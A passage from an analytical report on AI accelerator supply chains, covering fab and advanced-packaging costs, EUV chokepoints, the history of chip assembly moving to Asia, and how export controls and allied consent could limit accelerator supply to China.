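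Varadarajan and colleagues expected Taiwan's share of this logic capacity to fall to 47 percent by 2032 and the American share to reach 28 percent. Their European forecast included a German fab that Intel cancelled in 2025. Their American forecast may be too low, because TSMC has since added $200 billion to its planned investment in Arizona.

### Cost and time

The capital costs in the table are rough estimates. In 2022, TSMC planned to spend $40 billion on two Phoenix fabs that would make 600,000 wafers a year, or $800,000 for each wafer of monthly capacity. Making a million accelerators a year, each with two large dies, takes about 3,100 to 5,200 wafers a month at the yields Epoch AI assumes, so the fab capacity would cost about $2.5 billion to $4.2 billion.

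TSMC's 2026 packaging budget of $6 billion to $13 billion also covers testing, masks and other items. If all of it paid for the 70,000 wafers a month of capacity that TSMC may add in 2027, capacity for each monthly wafer would cost $86,000 to $186,000. A million accelerators need about 5,500 CoWoS wafers a month at 3.5 reticles per package and 9,700 at 5.5. At the midpoints of these ranges, fabrication costs about three times as much as packaging. Part of the difference arises because the fabs are in the United States, while the packaging plants are mostly in Taiwan.

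The scanners cost little by comparison. At an assumed price of a little over $200 million each, one or two EUV machines are enough for a million accelerators a year. This assumes that a machine makes 2,000 wafer exposures a day and that a 3-nanometre wafer needs about 20 of them, so each machine supports 3,000 wafers a month. ASML has power because it is the only seller, so a fab that it refuses cannot get a machine elsewhere by paying more.

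Changing packager takes a customer two to three years, by the estimate quoted earlier, and changing foundry takes about five. C.C. Wei said on TSMC's July 2026 call that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process such as A14, build the capacity and ramp it up.

EUV took much longer. ASML shipped its first prototype machines in 2006, and chipmakers began volume production with EUV around 2019. Epoch AI thinks China's own advanced lithography machines are unlikely to arrive before 2030.

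EUV is a chokepoint, but it is probably not yet the bottleneck. ASML (2026) said in July that it could make about 65 standard EUV systems in 2026, planned to make 30 percent more in 2027 and was studying a similar increase for 2028. According to Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*, nearly all of the expanded capacity through 2027 already has buyers, including memory makers and Elon Musk's Terafab. If logic fabs got half of the 65 machines, they could still add nearly 100,000 3-nanometre wafers a month, about three-quarters of what TSMC made at the end of 2025. TSMC's finance chief said in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans. But because ASML's order books are full, a new foundry would have to wait for machines even if ASML were willing to sell to it.

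### How ordinary assembly moved to Asia

Packaging has spread across the world once before. In 1963 the American chipmaker Fairchild opened an assembly plant in a former rubber-shoe factory in Hong Kong, according to Electronics Weekly's *The First SE Asian Semiconductor Plant* (2016). Assembly then made up most of a chip's cost. The Chip History Center's *Going Off-Shore* explains that Fairchild's competitors were building automated lines, while Fairchild wanted a method that needed less capital and found workers in Hong Kong for 12 cents an hour. In the Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor* (2007), a former employee recalls that the plant had 5,000 employees by the end of 1966.

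Other American companies soon followed. Yoffie (1993), in *Foreign Direct Investment in Semiconductors*, dates the main shift to 1964–1972. Wages abroad were as much as 90 percent lower, which could halve the total cost of making a chip. From 1963, American tariffs on chips assembled abroad from American parts applied only to the value added there. From 1967, Mexico, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and South Korea offered foreign manufacturers tax holidays and other incentives.

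Fairchild opened a Singapore plant in December 1969, according to Nanyang Technological University's *Fairchild in Singapore*. Intel opened its first assembly site outside the United States in Penang in 1972, according to Tech Wire Asia's *How Intel pioneered the semiconductor industry in Malaysia* (2023). By 1974, American companies had 103 assembly operations but only 33 fabrication operations abroad. Malaysia had 14 of the assembly operations.

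By 1978, Yoffie reports, more than 80 percent of the semiconductors shipped in the United States came from assembly and test plants overseas. American companies still did about 80 percent of their fabrication at home. Most assembly had moved overseas in about 15 years.

The next table shows where assembly, testing and packaging are done now. The capacity shares come from Varadarajan and colleagues, and the plant counts from the industry association SEMI (2026).

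| Territory | Share of capacity, 2022 | OSAT plants, 2026 | Chipmakers' own plants, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 30% | over 150 | about 45 |
| Taiwan | 28% | over 130 | not given |
| Southeast Asia | about 20% | over 60 | over 50 |
| South Korea | 9% | not given | not given |
| Japan | 6% | not given | not given |
| United States | 3% | not given | nearly 20 in all the Americas |
| Europe | 3% | not given | not given |

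SemiMedia's *Malaysia captures 13% of global packaging, assembly and testing services market share* (2024) repeats the common estimate that Malaysia has 13 percent of the world market. Varadarajan and colleagues put Malaysia's share of capacity below 10 percent, perhaps because they measure plants rather than sales of services. They expect countries outside the established centres, mainly in Southeast Asia, to increase their combined share from 20 to 27 percent by 2032.

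At first, Fairchild, Intel and other American companies owned the overseas packaging plants, so the work spread to new countries but stayed with the same firms. In 1974 the plants were widely dispersed, but American managers still decided whose chips they assembled. Large Asian packagers came later. ASE, now the biggest OSAT, was founded in 1984, two decades after Fairchild arrived in Hong Kong.

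### Why CoWoS is a poor match for the 1960s

Cheap labour drove the first move, but it matters much less to an accelerator designer. Fairchild's customers bought chips that cost a few dollars, so saving a dollar could decide an order. Bernstein's estimate of $900 to $1,000 for CoWoS covers materials and equipment as well as labour, so even free labour would save only a small percentage of the accelerator's price.

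Assembly was also easy to separate from fabrication. Yoffie notes that a company could move it to another site without significantly slowing what it learned from making chips. CoWoS is harder to separate because a fab makes the silicon for the interposer, and SoIC brings part of the packaging into the fab. Mistakes also cost more now, since a failed accelerator package wastes thousands of dollars in dies and HBM, while a badly assembled memory chip in the 1970s wasted a few dollars.

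Industry figures for "advanced packaging" can hide these differences. Varadarajan and colleagues put advanced packaging at about 46 percent of the $95 billion packaging and test market. But they say that highly automated assembly of several chiplets (small dies that together form one product) is only a small part of advanced packaging, and that a limited number of companies can do it. A country may therefore have a large advanced packaging industry but no plant that can assemble a Blackwell.

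The most useful lesson from the history may be that plants tend to stay where they are. By 1992, automation had cut direct labour costs to 10 to 20 cents per chip in Southeast Asia and 12 to 50 cents in the United States. This largely removed the original reason for going abroad, yet companies kept their Asian plants and expanded many of them. Yoffie calls this a puzzle. If CoWoS is similarly slow to move, TSMC will keep doing most of this packaging in Taiwan long after other places are able to do it.

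### What another packaging plant adds

An accelerator needs dies, memory and packaging together, so output depends on whichever is scarcest. For an accelerator with two compute dies and eight memory stacks,

N = min(D ÷ 2, M ÷ 8, P)

where *D* is the number of good dies available in a year, *M* the number of memory stacks, *P* the number of packages the plants can process and *N* the number they can start. More packaging increases output only while *P* is the smallest of the three terms.

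Suppose a country with no advanced fab, such as Malaysia, opens a CoWoS-class plant that can process 10,000 wafers a month. At 16 packages per wafer, that is 1.9 million packages a year. TSMC sells the country's customers enough dies for 500,000 accelerators, and they can buy enough memory for one million.

Suppose a country has the stocks that Patel and colleagues attribute to Huawei, 2.9 million TSMC dies and 13 million HBM stacks, and wants to use them within a year. Its interposers are three reticles in size, so 21 fit on a wafer. The table shows how many accelerators, in millions, each input could supply before packaging failures.

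| Situation | Dies | Memory | Packaging | Accelerators started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dies of its own, TSMC sells | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Same, with twice the packaging | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Same, but TSMC refuses | 0 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Stockpiled dies, no packaging | 1.45 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Stockpiled dies, 3,000 wafers a month | 1.45 | 1.6 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Stockpiled dies, 6,000 wafers a month | 1.45 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.45 |
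| Stockpiled dies, 12,000 wafers a month | 1.45 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 1.45 |

In the first country, a second plant adds nothing, and neither plant is of any use for accelerators if TSMC stops selling dies. The country does gain jobs and perhaps some influence over customers who need its capacity, but it depends on TSMC as much as before. If it keeps eight weeks' worth of dies in stock, it can make about 77,000 accelerators after TSMC stops selling before it has to stop production.

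In the second country, the first 6,000 wafers a month of packaging capacity turn otherwise unusable parts into almost 1.5 million packages. At the 80 percent yield that Epoch AI assumes for Huawei, nearly 1.2 million of them would work. Additional packaging capacity produces no more packages because there are no dies left.

China was in roughly this position in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped about 1.3 million Ascend accelerators in those two years, many with TSMC dies. If no packager in China had been able to join those dies to HBM, Huawei would have had to find a foreign company willing to do it, and most of these accelerators might not exist. The US government had therefore already lost a useful means of control when packaging spread to China, before Arizona had any CoWoS lines.

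The same spread matters less in 2026, when HBM is China's scarcest input. Extra packaging lines would add almost no output until China had more HBM.

That could change by 2030. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei could produce computing power that year equal to 12 million to 18 million NVIDIA H100s. If each Huawei accelerator equalled two H100s, roughly what the company's targets for the Ascend 970 imply, Huawei would need to make 6 million to 9 million accelerators. A wafer holds about twelve interposers of the size estimated earlier for the 970, so at an 80 percent yield Huawei would need packaging capacity of 52,000 to 78,000 wafers a month. That is three to five times the 16,000 that SJ Semiconductor plans. Packaging could then become China's scarcest input, although Chinese companies have four years to build the plants.

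### Lasting chokepoint or passing shortage

Some policy researchers expect packaging to remain a weak point for a long time. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, rejects the old view that packaging is low-value work and supports subsidies to build advanced capacity in the United States. CSET researcher John VerWey told CNBC, in remarks repeated by the brokerage Webull, that packaging can become a bottleneck "very quickly" if companies do not invest ahead of the coming rise in fab output. His argument is good because every new fab creates work for packagers, and if a packaging line is ordered too late, finished dies sit in storage.

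VerWey's warning is conditional, though, and TSMC has been investing. A packaging line also takes less time to build than a fab, so a company building its own fabs should have time to prepare. I-Connect007's *Too Important to Ignore* calls TSMC's packaging capacity a potential bottleneck through 2028 and forecasts mass production of panel-based CoPoS around 2029, which is consistent with a long but temporary shortage.

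American officials have treated packaging as a capability to deny China as well as one the United States needs. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, the December 2024 rules restricted additional equipment for advanced packaging, along with tools for HBM and other memory. The best reason for such controls is that TSMC's lead depends on experience, which rivals can gain only by running production lines, and restricting tools limits how many lines they can run. But SJ Semiconductor reached large-scale production of silicon interposers while on the Entity List, so the controls have at most slowed this kind of learning.

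Asia Times, by contrast, expected TSMC's rapid expansion to eliminate the CoWoS bottleneck. That prediction was at best early, since in July 2026 Wei still described packaging as a limit on his customers' growth. Asia Times also considered Chinese packaging relatively immune to American restrictions, because China already had a large and sophisticated industry. That view has held up better, although "immune" is too strong for an industry that imports its best bonders and testers.

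Wilcox (2026), in *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach*, gives a legal reason for doubting that controls can work. When Tongfu bought into AMD's packaging plants in 2016, it received a permanent, royalty-free licence to use AMD's packaging technology for any customer. No later export rule can take that knowledge back. However, AMD could license only what it owned, so the agreement would not have given Tongfu the process settings that TSMC uses for CoWoS or for the silicon-bridge packages it developed afterwards. The licence helps explain why Tongfu is good at packaging processors, but it is weak evidence that Tongfu can package large accelerators.

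More broadly, *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the think tank CSIS, finds that controls have led Chinese companies to replace American technology with other suppliers' products ("design out") or to develop new methods that avoid it ("design around"). A control may therefore shorten the life of the chokepoint it uses. It is uncertain how much of this shift the controls caused. A companion column, *Designing Out U.S. Technology*, says that they accelerated China's efforts but did not change its policy of developing its own industry. SJ Semiconductor's history fits that account, since the company was already six years old when BIS put it on the Entity List.

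The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because a shortage at TSMC can last for years without giving anyone much power over China. Those who expect the shortage to continue have been right so far about buyers who depend on TSMC. Packaging has already failed as a way to stop China from making accelerators at all, but it may still limit the size and number of packages China can make. Tech Policy Press' *Technology restrictions have become a central instrument of economic statecraft* calls chipmaking equipment perhaps the most genuine chokepoint in the technology competition, and the comparison of EUV with packaging supports that judgement.

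### How many governments have to agree

Governments can block the supply of accelerators completely if every government with jurisdiction over any one essential step agrees. The minimum number of governments needed is therefore the number at the step with the fewest. For each step, the next table counts the territories outside China with plants that could supply a leading accelerator in volume. For memory, it counts the territories that fabricate HBM dies.

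The slow case for 2030 assumes that CoWoS-class packaging reaches no new country, even though TSMC and Amkor open their Arizona plants. The fast case follows an April 2026 DIGITIMES report that describes a shift from one centre to several, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and Malaysia. Both cases assume that Japan gains advanced fabrication and that Micron's planned Idaho fab makes memory for HBM.

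| Step | End of 2026 | 2030, slow packaging diffusion | 2030, fast packaging diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging | 2: Taiwan, United States | 2: Taiwan, United States | 5: Taiwan, United States, Japan, South Korea, Malaysia |
| Advanced dies | 4: Taiwan, South Korea, United States, Ireland | 5: the same and Japan | 5: the same and Japan |
| HBM | 3: South Korea, Taiwan, Japan | 4: the same and the United States | 4: the same and the United States |
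| Fewest needed | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Washington needs only Taiwan's consent to secure the refusal today, and that would remain true if diffusion is slow. If diffusion is fast, its best option would be to work through memory, which would require the consent of South Korea, Taiwan and Japan. Japan might offer a shortcut if it were willing to use its hold on build-up film.

However, even an incomplete refusal can be effective. A customer that TSMC turned away would need about five years to move a design to Samsung or Intel. If Taiwan and the United States stopped TSMC from selling dies to a particular country, very few accelerators would reach it from elsewhere for several years, whether two countries or five could package them. For a country without its own dies, the rapid spread of packaging therefore makes little difference until fabrication also spreads to other firms.

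The number of countries that must cooperate is different for China because China can already make dies and package them. Washington's most effective restriction in 2026 is on HBM, and it depends on South Korea, Taiwan and Japan keeping that memory from China. As Chinese memory output grows, restrictions on chipmaking tools will matter more. The Netherlands alone can keep EUV machines from China. It licensed one sale in 2018 but let the licence lapse the next year under American pressure, and ASML never shipped the machine. Restricting the older immersion machines that SMIC uses also requires Japan's agreement, because Nikon makes them too. The spread of packaging to Malaysia or Arizona would not change any of these numbers.

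Allies also have to agree quickly. Patel and colleagues note that Japan and the Netherlands often match American tool controls six months late or not at all, which gives Chinese companies time to stockpile. According to Tech Policy Press, Dutch sales of advanced lithography equipment to China doubled in 2023 and again in 2024, and ASML and Tokyo Electron still service machines inside Chinese fabs. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would press allies to align their rules by extending American jurisdiction over products made with American technology. If it passed, Washington would rely less on its allies' consent and more on their companies' willingness to obey American law.
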